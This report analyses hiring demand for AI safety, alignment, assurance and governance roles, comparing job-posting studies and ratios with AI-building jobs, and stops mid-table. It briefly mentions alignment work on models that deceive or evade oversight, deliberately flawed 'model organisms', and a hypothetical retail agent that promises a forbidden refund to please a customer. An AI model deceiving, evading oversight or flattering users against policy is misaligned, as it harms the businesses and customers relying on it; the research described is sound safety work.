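# Career demand for AI safety and alignment expertise at large companies and in regulated industries

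## What do companies mean by AI safety, alignment and assurance work?

AI safety work aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm, failing at their task or breaking the law. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, hire people for this work. So do deployers, which are organizations such as banks, hospitals, insurers and retailers that use AI systems in their own operations, whether or not they built them.

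Figures for "AI safety hiring" can cover very different jobs. One person may spend a week training a language model to get around its developer's safeguards, to test whether they hold, while another checks that a retailer has a record of every AI tool its staff use. The work can be divided into four kinds: alignment research, safety engineering, AI assurance and AI governance. This report uses "safety and governance roles" for all four.

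### The four kinds of work

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and on detecting when they do not. The main corporate employers are frontier developers, and the usual titles are research scientist and research engineer. The job posting *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists projects such as training language models to defeat the company's own safety techniques, running experiments in which AI systems debate one another, and writing scripts that generate test questions about a model's reasoning. Some of the team's researchers work on "scalable oversight", which means keeping a model honest even where it outperforms the people checking it. Others build "model organisms", models with a deliberate flaw, to study how misalignment might arise. The advertised salary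 is $350,000 to $500,000 a year.

Safety engineering means building and running the tests, filters and monitoring that limit harm from a particular AI system. It is closer to ordinary software work. The person hired for Anthropic's *Software Engineer, Safeguards* role will build systems that detect misuse by businesses that connect their own software to the model, sometimes act against it automatically, and pass other cases to analysts for review. Anthropic prefers candidates who have worked on spam, fraud or abuse. The analysts do safety engineering too, though many come from outside software. In July 2026, Axios' *Help wanted* counted 32 openings at Anthropic for people to prevent misuse, including specialists in explosives, nuclear weapons, financial scams and cybercrime.

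AI assurance means producing evidence, through testing, validation or audit, that an AI system meets stated requirements. The evidence is usually for someone else, such as a customer, board or regulator. Typical job titles are AI auditor and model validator. Developers and deployers can do this work themselves or pay a third party, according to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). The roadmap gives the example of the British Standards Institution, which examines a client's algorithms, models and datasets to verify that the system performs as intended. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) distinguishes audits of a model from audits of its impact, of the company's governance and of the company's compliance with law.

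AI governance covers the policies, records, approvals and legal compliance by which an organisation controls its use of AI. Every kind of deployer needs some of it. Walmart's *Senior Manager, Specialty Compliance and Ethics*, a post advertised in July 2026, turns new laws into controls, works with engineers to build them into the company's software, and keeps testing how staff and systems use AI. Walmart asks for either a bachelor's degree in business, human resources or a related field and four years in compliance, law, project management or similar work, or six years of such work without the degree. It also requires three years' experience with Microsoft Office at an intermediate level. The salary range is $90,000 to $180,000, and its maximum is about half the minimum of Anthropic's range for alignment researchers.

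Much AI governance work falls to existing departments. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues, 2025) draws on a spring 2024 survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories, run by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The privacy function had primary responsibility for AI governance in 22% of cases, legal and compliance in another 22%, and IT in 17%. The privacy figure may be high, because the IAPP probably reaches more privacy staff than most pollsters would. The wider pattern is still plausible, because companies often start by adding questions about AI to the privacy assessments they already carry out.

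Safety roles are usually compared with model-building roles, which are jobs whose main task is to develop, train or deploy AI systems, such as machine learning engineer or AI engineer. At AI developers, the line between the two groups is blurred. Anthropic's *Machine Learning Engineer, Safeguards* has a model-building title and the daily work is training models, but the job is safety engineering because the models exist to catch harmful behaviour. An Anthropic research job on reward models, which score another model's answers during training, is harder to classify because the company wants the work to improve both capabilities and safety. A statistician could defensibly put it in either group, and software that sorts postings by keyword will classify it by the words in the posting.

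### Responsible AI, AI ethics, and trust and safety

Employers rarely use the four names consistently, and three older labels cut across them.

"AI ethics" and "responsible AI" overlap most with governance and assurance. People who use them tend to have fairness, transparency and accountability in mind, but the labels can stretch to nearly everything. Rismani and Moon (2023), in *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, collected 79 job postings from March 2020 to March 2022 and interviewed 14 people who held such jobs. They found seven occupations:

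- technical researcher (24 postings)
- researcher in law, philosophy or social science (14)
- data scientist (10)
- engineer (8)
- manager (7)
- policy analyst (4)
- director (4)

The technical researchers worked on alignment, safety, fairness, privacy and explainability. The data scientists did the usual work of collecting data and building and testing models, but they also checked for fairness and did some reading of regulations. So a "responsible AI" job could belong to any of the four kinds, or be a model-building job with extra duties. Rismani and Moon searched for phrases such as "AI ethics lead" and added postings from mailing lists, so their counts show the variety of these jobs but little about their proportions.

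"Trust and safety" comes from online platforms, where it refers to the staff who deal with fraud, harassment and prohibited content. It overlaps mainly with safety engineering. Anthropic lists its Safeguards jobs under "Safeguards (Trust & Safety)", and much of the work is similar to catching spammers at a social network.

A "governance" job title can also be misleading, because the work may be safety engineering. For one AI governance job, Walmart Canada preferred candidates who had built or led an AI red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weak points.

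### The three lines

Large firms commonly divide responsibility for risk among three groups. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) publishes the standard description, the "three lines" model (formerly "three lines of defence"). The model applies to an AI system as follows.

1. The first line is the team that builds or runs the system, together with its managers. They own the risk.
2. The second line consists of specialists in risk, compliance, law or security. They advise the first line, monitor it and challenge its decisions. They are still part of management, and the IIA considers them never fully independent of it.
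3. The third line is internal audit. The auditors check the work of both other groups and answer to the board. To stay independent they take no management decisions, and they decline to give assurance on anything they have recently been responsible for.

Safety engineering sits mostly in the first line and AI governance mostly in the second. Assurance can belong to the second or third line, or to an outside firm. The lines are roles, and one person may hold two of them. Walmart's senior manager, for example, helps to design controls and then tests and monitors the use of AI. Alignment research doesn't fit well into these lines. Schuett thought technical safety teams could in principle take on second-line duties, but noted that they rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management, and advised companies against giving them those duties.

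The three lines model spread through finance after the crisis of 2007–2008. Banks already had a related practice, model risk management, in which people who did not build a model validate and monitor it. Schuett cites a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, in which 88% said their firm had adopted the three lines; among financial institutions the figure was 96%. Only firms with an internal audit department could answer, so the share among all firms must be lower. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces harm, and critics point out that second-line staff may see only what first-line staff choose to show them. A firm that seriously applies the model to AI needs staff in each line who understand AI.

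Frontier developers were slow to adopt the model. In December 2022, Schuett found no sign that the big technology companies or the AI laboratories had done so. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* now sets out something very close to it. The chapter is part of a voluntary code that developers can use to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Under the code, executives such as the head of research own the risks of an AI model. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors their work and must not also run research or product development. A head of internal audit, or someone in a similar role, gives assurance to the board.

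### An example: the retailer's customer-service agent

Suppose a retailer wants an AI agent to answer customers' questions about their orders and issue refunds. It buys access to a model from a frontier developer and connects the model to its order records. The retailer and the developer now share the safety work, roughly as follows.

| Company | Who | Task | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Alignment researcher | Tests before release whether the model deceives people or evades oversight | Alignment research |
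| Developer | Safeguards engineer | Builds monitors that spot abuse in customers' traffic, including the retailer's | Safety engineering |
| Developer | Enforcement analyst | Reviews the cases that the monitors flag and acts on breaches of the usage policy | Safety engineering |
| Developer | Risk officer | Checks that the research and product teams followed the company's safety framework | AI governance |
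| Developer | Internal auditor | Tells the board whether those checks are adequate | AI assurance |
| Retailer | Product team (first line) | Writes the agent's instructions, caps the refunds it can give, tests it and watches it in use | Safety engineering |
| Retailer | AI governance manager (second line) | Approves the use, turns legal duties into controls and tests the controls | AI governance |
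| Retailer | Privacy lawyer (second line) | Advises on which customer data the agent may read | AI governance |
| Retailer | Internal auditor (third line) | Samples conversations and approvals and reports gaps to the board | AI assurance |
| Outside firm | AI auditor | Tests whether the agent treats groups of customers differently, if the retailer wants an independent opinion | AI assurance |

The retailer has no alignment researcher and would have little work for one. Its agent might promise a refund that company policy forbids. If the product team left the policy out of the instructions, the product team can fix it. If the policy was in the instructions and the model gave the customer a more pleasant answer anyway, the fault lies in how the developer trained it. The retailer can then add a filter, limit the agent's powers or change supplier, but it usually cannot retrain the model. Its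 auditors also cannot see everything they might want to. UK assurance firms have told the UK government that lack of access to information about AI systems is a barrier to their work, and commercial confidentiality is one reason they lack it.

The retailer's half of the table is close to what Walmart describes in *Digital Trust*. The company reports that its board has given oversight of AI to the audit committee and that a dedicated team handles responsible AI. It also says that staff keep a list of approved internal tools, evaluate higher-impact systems for risks to individuals and test systems before deployment. Walmart also runs a shopping assistant for customers, Sparky. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't give the number of staff who do the AI work.

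### From ethics teams to the present mix

The corporate jobs grew out of a movement that began around 2015, when companies, governments and academics started to publish principles, checklists and auditing tools for AI. Technology companies then needed people to put the principles into practice. Microsoft, for example, set up an internal ethics committee, Aether. Rismani and Moon discuss a study of Silicon Valley in which Moss and Metcalf called the new staff "ethics owners", people who had to turn public pressure into company procedure. Often only large technology companies could afford such staff. Smaller firms relied on public guidance or hired consultants, which helped create a market for AI auditing.

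When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, laboratories the size of OpenAI and DeepMind usually had neither a risk management team nor an internal audit team, according to Schuett. ChatGPT and its successors left developers with a mass-market product to oversee, and thousands of organisations that had never trained a model now had to govern the use of one. Several technology companies closed ethics or safety teams in the following years, but the work spread elsewhere. By spring 2024, 77% of the organisations in the survey that Sentinella and colleagues used were working on AI governance, including 30% of those that did not yet use AI.

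Much of that work went to people who already had another job. Bloomberg Government's *AI Boom Compels Corporate Privacy Chiefs to Reinvent Themselves* (2026) describes chief privacy officers moving into AI governance and data security. Companies have also created dedicated posts, some of them senior. Walmart's *Director, Specialty Compliance and Ethics*, for example, leads compliance strategy for AI across the life of each system. Teams at AI developers now range from alignment researchers to weapons specialists. In July 2026, OpenAI was advertising for a researcher in biological and chemical risks at $295,000 to $445,000.

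### Why the count depends on the words

The number of "AI safety jobs" can vary manyfold depending on which kinds of work are counted. Anthropic told Axios that it employs "hundreds" of people dedicated to safety, which seems to include misuse analysts as well as researchers. The UK government estimates that 12,500 people work in AI assurance in Britain alone.

The number of employers varies just as much. The experts who led drafting of the European Commission's chapter assumed that the AI Act's duties for the most advanced models would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, and most corporate alignment research takes place at companies of that sort. The UK roadmap reports over 524 companies operating in the British assurance market. It also estimates that there are 161 "UK-based assurance firms", so two counts under the same label in the same country can differ more than threefold.

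Governance is the hardest kind to count because so many people do it alongside other work. According to IAPP's *When AI governance lands on privacy's desk*, 68% of privacy professionals have taken on AI governance responsibilities. Counting by job title misses those whose title is still privacy lawyer or data protection officer.

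## How much has demand grown since 2018?

US employers asked for ethics skills in about 6% of their AI vacancies in 2018 and about 10% in 2023. The shares for governance skills were about the same. Newer counts also rose, by between 36% and 91% in a year, but they measure different things and cannot be combined into a single series from 2018 to 2026.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from job postings, which show what employers say they want but not whom they hire. Figures for actual staff are scarce.

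### Four million postings, 2018–2023

The largest study is *AI Ethics and Governance in the Job Market* (Wiese, Subbu Rathinam and colleagues, 2025), by a team at Purdue and Georgetown universities. It used US job postings from Lightcast, which sells labour market data. Lightcast scrapes more than 65,000 websites worldwide, including company career pages and job boards. It removes duplicates and matches the text of each posting to its own standard list of skills. The team then selected postings in two passes.

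1. They picked 72 AI skills from Lightcast's list and pulled out the US postings that asked for them. This gave 4,457,851 postings for AI-related jobs over the six years.
2. Within those postings they searched for 30 ethics keywords and 58 governance keywords. They asked GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to suggest words, added others from earlier studies, and revised the lists over several rounds with expert review. The ethics terms included fairness, transparency, privacy and bias. The governance terms included compliance, risk management, oversight and policy development.

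The second pass produced these counts:

- 388,107 postings with an ethics keyword
- 367,439 postings with a governance keyword
- 114,913 postings with both

Some postings are included in both of the first two numbers. Counting each posting once gives a total of about 640,600, or 14% of all the AI postings. That is roughly 107,000 a year, which fits the team's statement that US employers now request more than 100,000 such professionals annually.

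In the best-known result, Wiese and colleagues write that around 6% of AI postings "featured ethics and governance skills" in 2018 and around 10% did five years later. This could mean postings with either kind of skill, with both, or with each kind counted separately. Over the whole period, 8.7% of AI postings had an ethics keyword and 8.2% had a governance keyword, while 14.4% had at least one of the two and 2.6% had both. The 6% and 10% figures probably describe each kind separately, because only the separate averages fall between them. Governance skills were more common at first, and ethics skills moved slightly ahead from 2021.

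### The dip of 2023

The number of AI postings nearly doubled between 2018 and 2022, then fell almost to its 2018 level in 2023. The team thinks the drop may reflect that year's technology layoffs. They also cite Stanford's AI Index for 2024, which found that every group of AI skills except generative AI lost market share in Lightcast's data in 2023. They say postings for ethics and governance skills seem to have fallen less than AI postings in general.

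This makes the rise from 6% to 10% harder to interpret. Suppose there were 100 AI postings in 2018 and 6 of them asked for ethics skills. The total would have risen to nearly 200 by 2022 and fallen back to about 100 in 2023, when 10 would have asked for ethics skills. The number of ethics postings would have grown by two-thirds over five years, or about 11% a year.

Ethics postings cannot have both risen steadily as a share of AI postings and held up in number in 2023. If their number held steady in 2023, there were also about 10 of them in 2022, out of nearly 200 AI postings. That is about 5%, slightly lower than in 2018, so the whole rise in the share would have come in a single year, because the number of other AI vacancies fell. If the share had already reached 9% by 2022, there were about 18 ethics postings that year, and the fall to 10 in 2023 was nearly as steep as the fall in AI postings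 overall.

A second measure in the study avoids the problem by using all postings in an industry as the denominator, rather than only AI postings. In the leading industries, with finance and insurance at the top, the share of postings that listed ethics and governance skills rose steadily from about 0.25% to about 0.5% by 2022, then stalled. This suggests that, up to 2022, the skills spread about as fast as AI hiring. The increase is good evidence that demand grew, but weaker evidence that employers came to care more about ethics and governance for each AI job they advertised.

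### What the keywords catch

Because "privacy", "compliance" and "risk management" are all keywords, the governance group can include postings that mention AI and one of these subjects even when the job is not to govern AI. For example, a bank's posting for a data scientist to build a fraud model can be counted if it lists both machine learning and risk management among the skills. So can a posting for an engineer who must know privacy law because the training data includes customer records.

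Wiese and colleagues note that a data scientist or risk manager in their sample might spend much or only some of their time on AI ethics or governance, and that most people in the sample would not have a title like "AI Governance Lead". They list as an important limitation that their study does not separate core specialists from people on the edge of the field.

Stricter searches find far fewer jobs. Rismani and Moon looked for dedicated responsible AI jobs and collected 79 in two years. The career site Ladders, which specialises in well-paid jobs, found 5,613 postings in which employers asked for AI ethics, but only two had the title "AI ethicist", according to *The hottest new job pays over $200k* (Royle, 2026). Ladders founder Marc Cenedella told Royle that companies mostly hire compliance directors, risk managers and engineers and add the AI duties to their job descriptions. His account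 fits the survey evidence that existing departments take on much of the governance work.

The team's contract with Lightcast prevents it from publishing the final keyword lists, so other researchers have only examples of the terms. They cannot check how many of the hits are false or rerun exactly the same search on postings from 2024 onwards. The keywords also had to come from Lightcast's list of skills, so a new phrase counts only after Lightcast has adopted it. There is no category for alignment research, so a posting for an alignment researcher might fall in the ethics group if it mentions fairness, or in neither group.

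The growth rate is more reliable than the annual total. The team applied the same keywords to every year, so a constant share of false hits would not affect the growth rate. But a change in how employers write adverts could distort it. For example, if many employers began adding a standard line about data privacy to every technical posting, that would appear as growth in demand for ethics skills. The figure of 100,000 a year is best read as the number of AI vacancies that mentioned ethics or governance, and the number of dedicated jobs must be much smaller.

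### Counts from 2023 to 2026

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, runs a job board for work that could reduce the largest risks from AI, a much narrower category than Lightcast's AI postings. Its *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* reports a monthly average of 63 AI roles in 2023 and 105 in 2024, a rise of 67%. Most of the growth came during 2023, when AI postings in Lightcast's data fell sharply. The number levelled off in 2024, then reached a monthly record in January 2025.

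The board provides little information about large companies. Nonprofits posted the most jobs for most of the period, and companies and governments overtook them only briefly in early 2024. The board's staff noticed fewer safety-relevant postings at OpenAI over the previous year and more at Google DeepMind. The staff choose jobs by judgement and say they have become better at adding them, so part of the 67% increase may be due to better searching. At 105 a month, the board listed about 1,260 roles in 2024, roughly 1% of the number that match Wiese and colleagues' keywords each year.

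The clearest count for 2026 comes from Ladders. Royle reports that in the first eight and a half months of the year, the site found 2,529 postings that paid $100,000 or more and required AI ethics experience. That was 36% more than in the same period of 2025, which implies about 1,860 postings then. July was the biggest month on record. The comparison uses the same site, pay threshold and part of the year, but it would still mislead if Ladders carried many more listings of every kind in 2026. Royle says Ladders searched 72 million listings but doesn't split that total by year.

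The highest rate is LinkedIn's, a 91% rise in postings for AI safety jobs in 12 months. The figure comes from an article on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* ("Companies are sharply increasing their hiring of AI safety specialists", 2026), which links it to a talk by LinkedIn's chief executive, Dan Shapero, at the company's Talent Connect conference in autumn 2026. The talk did take place, as Burleigh (2026) quotes Shapero's remarks there about the large number of similar-looking applicants in *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications*. But InternetUA took its story from another site, Borgexpert, so the 91% is at least third-hand.

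InternetUA's account is somewhat credible because it also reports LinkedIn's estimate that AI has created almost 2 million jobs since 2023, which LinkedIn published in a press release on 1 October 2026. But InternetUA doesn't give a country, a starting number or a definition of an AI safety job for the 91% figure. Its examples are a data scientist on OpenAI's safety team, an Anthropic analyst who enforces child safety rules, a Google strategist for child and family safety policy, and a programme manager in Meta's integrity team. Three of the four look like trust and safety work. If LinkedIn counts such jobs, much of the growth could be in work that has little to do with alignment or with governance at a bank.

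### The 17% figure

Another figure, 17% growth in AI governance roles in 2025, is based on data that don't measure growth in those roles. HaystackID, a firm that handles electronic evidence for lawyers, published the figure in a summary of Stanford's latest AI Index.

The share of organisations that gave primary responsibility for AI governance to dedicated AI governance roles rose from 14% in 2024 to 17% in 2025, according to the responsible AI chapter of Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026). The figures come from a survey of business leaders in several regions, excluding China, by Stanford HAI (the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI) and the consultancy McKinsey.

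In the same responses, the share of organisations that put risk and compliance departments in charge rose twice as much, from 13% to 19%. Information security remained the most common choice at 21%, while data and analytics teams fell from 17% to 13%. The share of organisations with nobody in charge fell from 9% to 5%.

The survey supports the claim that more organisations have put specific people in charge of AI governance, and that they chose the risk and compliance department slightly more often than a new AI function. It doesn't measure the number of jobs. A company that appoints one head of AI governance counts the same as a company that builds a department of 50, and a company that doubles its AI governance staff but leaves the chief information security officer in charge isn't counted.

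### Why the rates differ so much

| Source | What is counted | Where | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiese and colleagues | AI postings with an ethics keyword, or with a governance keyword | US | 2018 to 2023 | Each from about 6% to about 10% of AI postings |
| 80,000 Hours | Roles that staff think could help reduce the largest AI risks | Its own job board | 2023 to 2024 | Up 67% |
| Stanford HAI | Organisations where dedicated roles lead AI governance | Several regions, without China | 2024 to 2025 | From 14% to 17% of organisations |
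| Royle, with data from Ladders | Postings at $100,000 or more that require AI ethics | Ladders' listings | First 8.5 months, 2025 to 2026 | Up 36% |
| InternetUA, with data from LinkedIn | "AI safety" postings, with no definition | Not given | 12 months to autumn 2026 | Up 91% |

Counts of jobs with fashionable titles can rise when companies rename existing jobs, even if they hire no one. PYMNTS's *AI Is Coming for Your Job Title* cites an analysis of the job site Indeed, in which the number of frequently advertised titles that mention AI rose from 264 in 2022 to 822 in early 2026. Nearly two-thirds were outside traditional technology fields. PYMNTS gives "responsible AI counsel" as an example and observes that many of these are familiar jobs with a new keyword. Relabelling probably affects counts of LinkedIn's "AI safety" more than counts of older terms like "compliance".

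A small increase can be a large percentage when the starting number is small. The 67% rise at 80,000 Hours was 42 extra roles a month. Wiese and colleagues' search found nearly 9,000 postings a month on average, so 42 more would have raised that figure by about half a percent. LinkedIn's 91% rise could mean a few hundred extra vacancies or tens of thousands.

The Lightcast study ends in a bad year for technology hiring, while the newer counts cover good years. According to PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026), US postings that require AI skills grew 66% in 2025. If a constant share of those postings mentioned ethics or governance, the number that did would also have risen 66%, without employers caring any more about either. Measuring a change in employers' interest therefore requires comparing the growth in safety jobs with the growth in AI jobs, using the same source and months.

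Wiese and colleagues cover only the US, and they suggest that the European Union might need more of these skills because it regulates AI more heavily. Their percentages may not apply to Europe, and LinkedIn's figure may not describe the US.

When job postings jump, the number of people employed usually grows by a much smaller percentage. If a company with 300 safety and governance staff advertises 20 posts one year and 38 the next, its postings rise by 90%. If it fills every post and nobody leaves, its staff grows from 320 at the end of the first year to 358 at the end of the second, an increase of 12%.

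The AI Index's yearly share of AI jobs also comes from Lightcast, but it isn't a reliable way to extend the 2018–2023 series. According to Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings*, Lightcast updates the list of AI skills behind the AI Index series every year, while Wiese and colleagues kept their keywords fixed. The AI Index series also counts ethics and governance skills as AI skills, so a posting can qualify as an AI job because it asks for AI governance. This makes it harder to compare governance jobs with AI jobs.

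Some comparisons are safe:

- 2018 with 2023 in Wiese and colleagues' data, as long as the reader remembers that AI postings fell sharply in the last year.
- 2025 with 2026 at Ladders, for well-paid jobs that require AI ethics.
- One year's answers with the next in the Stanford and McKinsey survey, for who leads AI governance. A shift of three points is small, though, and the mix of respondents may have changed.
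- LinkedIn's 91% with its other growth rates from the same period, if it defined the jobs in a similar way. InternetUA reports rises of 169% for AI forensic analysts and 226% for "forward-deployed" AI experts, who install AI in customers' systems. AI safety was growing fast, but other AI specialisms were growing faster.

Chaining these numbers, for example by raising the 10% from 2023 by 67%, 36% or 91%, would not give a reliable figure for 2026. The newer counts of job postings all show growth, and the 36% from Ladders is the best documented of the recent rates. Ladders and LinkedIn both make money from recruitment, so neither is neutral, but Ladders at least states the base and period for its figure.

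### What job postings leave out

Job postings miss people who take on new duties without changing employer. This matters a great deal for AI governance, which often falls to existing staff. If a bank makes its privacy team responsible for AI, its demand for AI governance has risen, but no vacancy appears. If a lawyer on that team later leaves, the posting for a replacement may not mention AI either.

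They also miss jobs that employers fill through personal contacts. 80,000 Hours says it often hears from organisations that would love to hire people with many years or decades of experience but may not advertise those jobs publicly. Its counts by seniority may therefore understate demand for senior people. Jobs at companies are presumably undercounted in the same way, especially those for the small number of senior alignment researchers who already know one another.

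Postings can also overstate hiring, because some never lead to a hire. The gap between postings and hires may be wide now because the overall job market is weak. LinkedIn puts global hiring 30% below its pre-pandemic level. Burleigh writes that the number of people hired each month in the US is close to its lowest in ten years, excluding the pandemic. A 91% rise in AI safety postings would be remarkable in such a market, but finding out how many people got the jobs requires payroll data or surveys of employers.

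Job postings are useful for tracking changes in what employers ask for, such as whether AI governance has become a normal requirement for risk managers. They appear quickly, number in the millions, and describe skills in the employer's own words. They are much less useful for estimating how many AI governance specialists a country has.

### Figures from sellers

Several widely repeated numbers come from organisations that sell training, or reach readers without any source attached.

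The *AI Risk Compliance Jobs Report 2026* (2026) counts 1,217 distinct roles, after removing duplicates, in a set of postings about AI governance, model risk, responsible AI or AI compliance. Its publisher, the Global Skill Development Council (GSDC), sells professional certificates, and an advertisement in the report claims that 68% of postings now explicitly request GSDC's AI Compliance Officer Certification. If that means 68% of the 1,217 roles, about 830 adverts would have to name this one certificate. GSDC could easily demonstrate this with a list of the adverts, and without one the claim deserves no weight. The count of 1,217 is more plausible, but it covers only one collection of postings and doesn't show how much demand has grown.

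AlgeriaTech's *A Job Category That Didn’t Exist Three Years Ago* reports growth of 150% a year for AI governance skills and 125% for AI ethics skills. The article gives no source beside either rate, though it credits a forecast in the same list to the research firm Forrester. It gives no country or starting number. The rates could be correct for a small set of postings, since a rise from 40 to 100 is also 150%. Applied to the whole labour market, they would mean that demand more than doubled in a year, compared with the 36% growth that Ladders found and LinkedIn's 91%.

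## How does it compare with demand for people who build AI systems?

Employers advertise far more jobs for building AI systems than for governing them. In the US they posted about 330,000 model-building roles in 2025, while roughly 19,000 vacancies asked for skills in AI ethics or governance. Demand for governance skills seems to be growing faster in percentage terms, but it started so low that the gap in the number of jobs is probably still widening. The published pay figures for the two groups overlap and don't show that either earns more.

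### What counts as building AI

A count of "AI jobs" can include people who train models, people who use AI tools in some other job, and people whose tasks AI may change. Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026), in *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, tried to count only the builders. They work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. They asked whether each job directly contributes to the technical development of an AI system, and whether it requires specialised technical knowledge of AI. Their rules were roughly these:

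- A job that clearly contributes to development counts, whatever knowledge it requires. A project manager on a team that trains models can qualify.
- A job that might contribute counts only if it clearly requires technical knowledge, such as experience with PyTorch, a software library for training models.
- A job that doesn't contribute never counts. An AI engineer who mainly teaches clients about AI development falls outside the definition.

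Experts labelled 1,023 job postings by hand, looking at the duties rather than just the listed skills. The team then wrote more than 60 labelling rules, used them to label 50,000 more postings, and trained a classifier on the result. They ran it on all of Lightcast's US postings from January 2010 to February 2026. In a test on 108 postings, the classifier found 96% of the AI development jobs, and 86% of the postings it picked out were correct. The test was small and had an unusually high share of AI jobs, so the error rate across all postings could differ.

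The classifier found 331,445 AI development postings in 2025, about 0.8% of all US postings that year. CSET's older method, which counted whole occupations, gives 80 million AI postings since 2010, compared with 1.6 million under the classifier. Job titles don't reliably identify AI development work either. Between 2010 and early 2026, 94% of postings for machine learning engineers were for AI development, but only 66% of those for AI engineers and 52% of those for data scientists.

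CSET's definition also covers some safety and governance roles, such as alignment researchers who train models. CSET's figure therefore counts alignment research and some safety engineering as building AI, so comparisons with it are mostly between builders and people in AI governance or assurance.

### How many vacancies there are

AI skills appeared in 2.5% of US job postings in 2025, according to Lightcast's *Four Takeaways from the 2026 Stanford AI Index* (2026). The economy chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts California's AI postings at 170,881, or 17.18% of the national total, which makes that total about 995,000. CSET's count of 331,445 is a third of this. The other two-thirds mentioned an AI skill but were mostly for work other than building AI.

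Nearly 90,000 of the postings named skills in agentic AI, software that takes actions by itself. That was 0.23% of all US postings, up from 0.06% in 2024. That one-year increase was more than three times the size of the entire AI governance category.

LinkedIn added 639,000 AI-related job postings in the US between 2023 and 2025, according to CBS News' *This is the fastest-growing job for young workers, LinkedIn says*. Of these, 75,000, or 12%, were for AI engineers, who build and run AI products and fit them into a company's work. LinkedIn's total for three years is well below Lightcast's for one. LinkedIn counts only postings on its own platform and seems to classify them by occupation, whereas Lightcast collects postings from many sites and, as Our World in Data explains, counts any posting that lists at least one AI skill as an AI job. Both totals include jobs that don't involve building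 AI systems. LinkedIn's includes data annotators, who label examples for models to learn from, according to Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026).

The best governance figure to compare with these comes from the same Lightcast data. Stanford HAI reports that 0.05% of US postings in 2025 listed a skill in the category "AI ethics, governance, and regulations". That is roughly 19,000 postings. Wiese and colleagues' estimate of more than 100,000 a year is much higher because their keywords included general terms such as privacy and compliance.

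Machine learning skills appeared in 0.99% of postings (about 385,000), about 20 times as many as AI governance skills.

### One governance job for every seven builders?

A smaller ratio, one governance job to seven building jobs, appears on the website of Vanta, which sells compliance software. The figure isn't Vanta's own. It comes from a guest post by Ali Hayat, chief executive of the compliance consultancy Axipro. Hayat (2026), in *The AI governance confidence gap*, describes a study of 3,519 AI-related postings on LinkedIn in eight EU countries. Axipro collected them over 30-day windows in mid-2026, removed duplicates and sorted them into two groups:

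- 3,004 builder roles, which develop and deploy AI systems
- 446 governance roles, which cover compliance, risk, model validation and related oversight

That is 6.7 builder roles for each governance role. The ratio ranged from 3.5 to 1 in Ireland to 16 to 1 in Sweden, with France at 11 to 1. (The two groups add up to 3,450 postings, and Hayat doesn't explain the other 69.)

The study has the advantage of sorting whole jobs rather than counting skills. Hayat also argues that errors in LinkedIn's data largely cancel out because they affect both groups. But errors cancel out only if they affect both groups equally, and the errors caused by Axipro's use of English search terms probably don't. A Spanish company is presumably more likely to advertise in Spanish for a compliance lawyer than for a machine learning engineer, so the search would miss more governance jobs than building jobs. Hayat accepts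 that the true ratio is likely to be narrower.

Ireland's result fits this explanation, because employers there are the most likely in the sample to advertise every kind of job in English. Its ratio of 3.5 to 1 may therefore be closer to the true ratio in the other countries than their own figures are, although local differences must matter too. Hayat suggests another possible reason for Ireland's low ratio, which is that American technology firms in Dublin bring mature compliance departments with them.

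Hayat concludes that companies are adopting AI much faster than they are building the capacity to check it. The study covers only one period, so it can't show how fast either is happening. The ratio doesn't establish a shortage either, because one governance manager may review dozens of systems, and a company that buys all its AI may need a governance manager but no builders. Axipro and Vanta would both benefit if readers believed there was a shortage.

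Other sources give much wider ratios:

| Source | Governance side | Compared with | Where and when | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hayat | Governance roles | Builder roles | Eight EU countries, mid-2026 | 1 to 7 |
| Stanford HAI, with Rathinam and Kinoshita | Postings with AI ethics or governance skills | AI development roles | US, 2025 | About 1 to 17 |
| Stanford HAI | Postings with AI ethics or governance skills | Postings with machine learning skills | US, 2025 | About 1 to 20 |
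| Indeed Hiring Lab | Postings that mention "responsible AI" | All AI postings | 22 countries, 2025 | About 1 to 110 |

The last row comes from Indeed Hiring Lab (2025), the research arm of the job site Indeed. It found the phrase "responsible AI" in 0.9% of AI postings, up from almost none in 2019. Many governance jobs never use the phrase, so 0.9% is roughly a lower bound on their share. The EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform summarises a study with a similar result for Europe. In that study, software developers, data analysts, data engineers and AI engineers made up nearly all AI-specific roles, and job adverts rarely mentioned AI ethics.

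About one in seven (14%) of the AI postings in Wiese and colleagues' data had an ethics or governance keyword. The match with Axipro's ratio is a coincidence, because many of those postings were for people who build AI systems.

For the US, the most useful ratio is about 1 to 17, because both figures come from Lightcast's postings for the same year. It is still imperfect, because some of the 19,000 governance postings are for builders and some governance jobs don't use any of the terms in Lightcast's category. For Europe, Axipro's 1 to 7 is a rough estimate from one month of adverts.

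### Why faster growth may not close the gap

Job postings listing AI skills grew quickly in 2025. Lightcast puts the rise at 55% in a year and 72% since 2022. PwC found a 66% rise, or about 472,000 more postings. The state figures in the last two editions of the AI Index imply a 51% rise. Jobs building AI systems account for only part of this growth. Rathinam and Kinoshita found that their share of all postings fell in 2023 and has risen since 2024.

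Demand for governance may be growing even faster. LinkedIn reportedly found that AI safety postings rose 91% in a year. If governance postings grew by 91% and building postings by 55%, Axipro's ratio of 1 to 7 would become about 1 to 5.7. This is only an illustration, because the three numbers come from different sources and describe different jobs.

| | Start | After one year |
|---|---|---|
| Governance postings | 1 | 1.91 |
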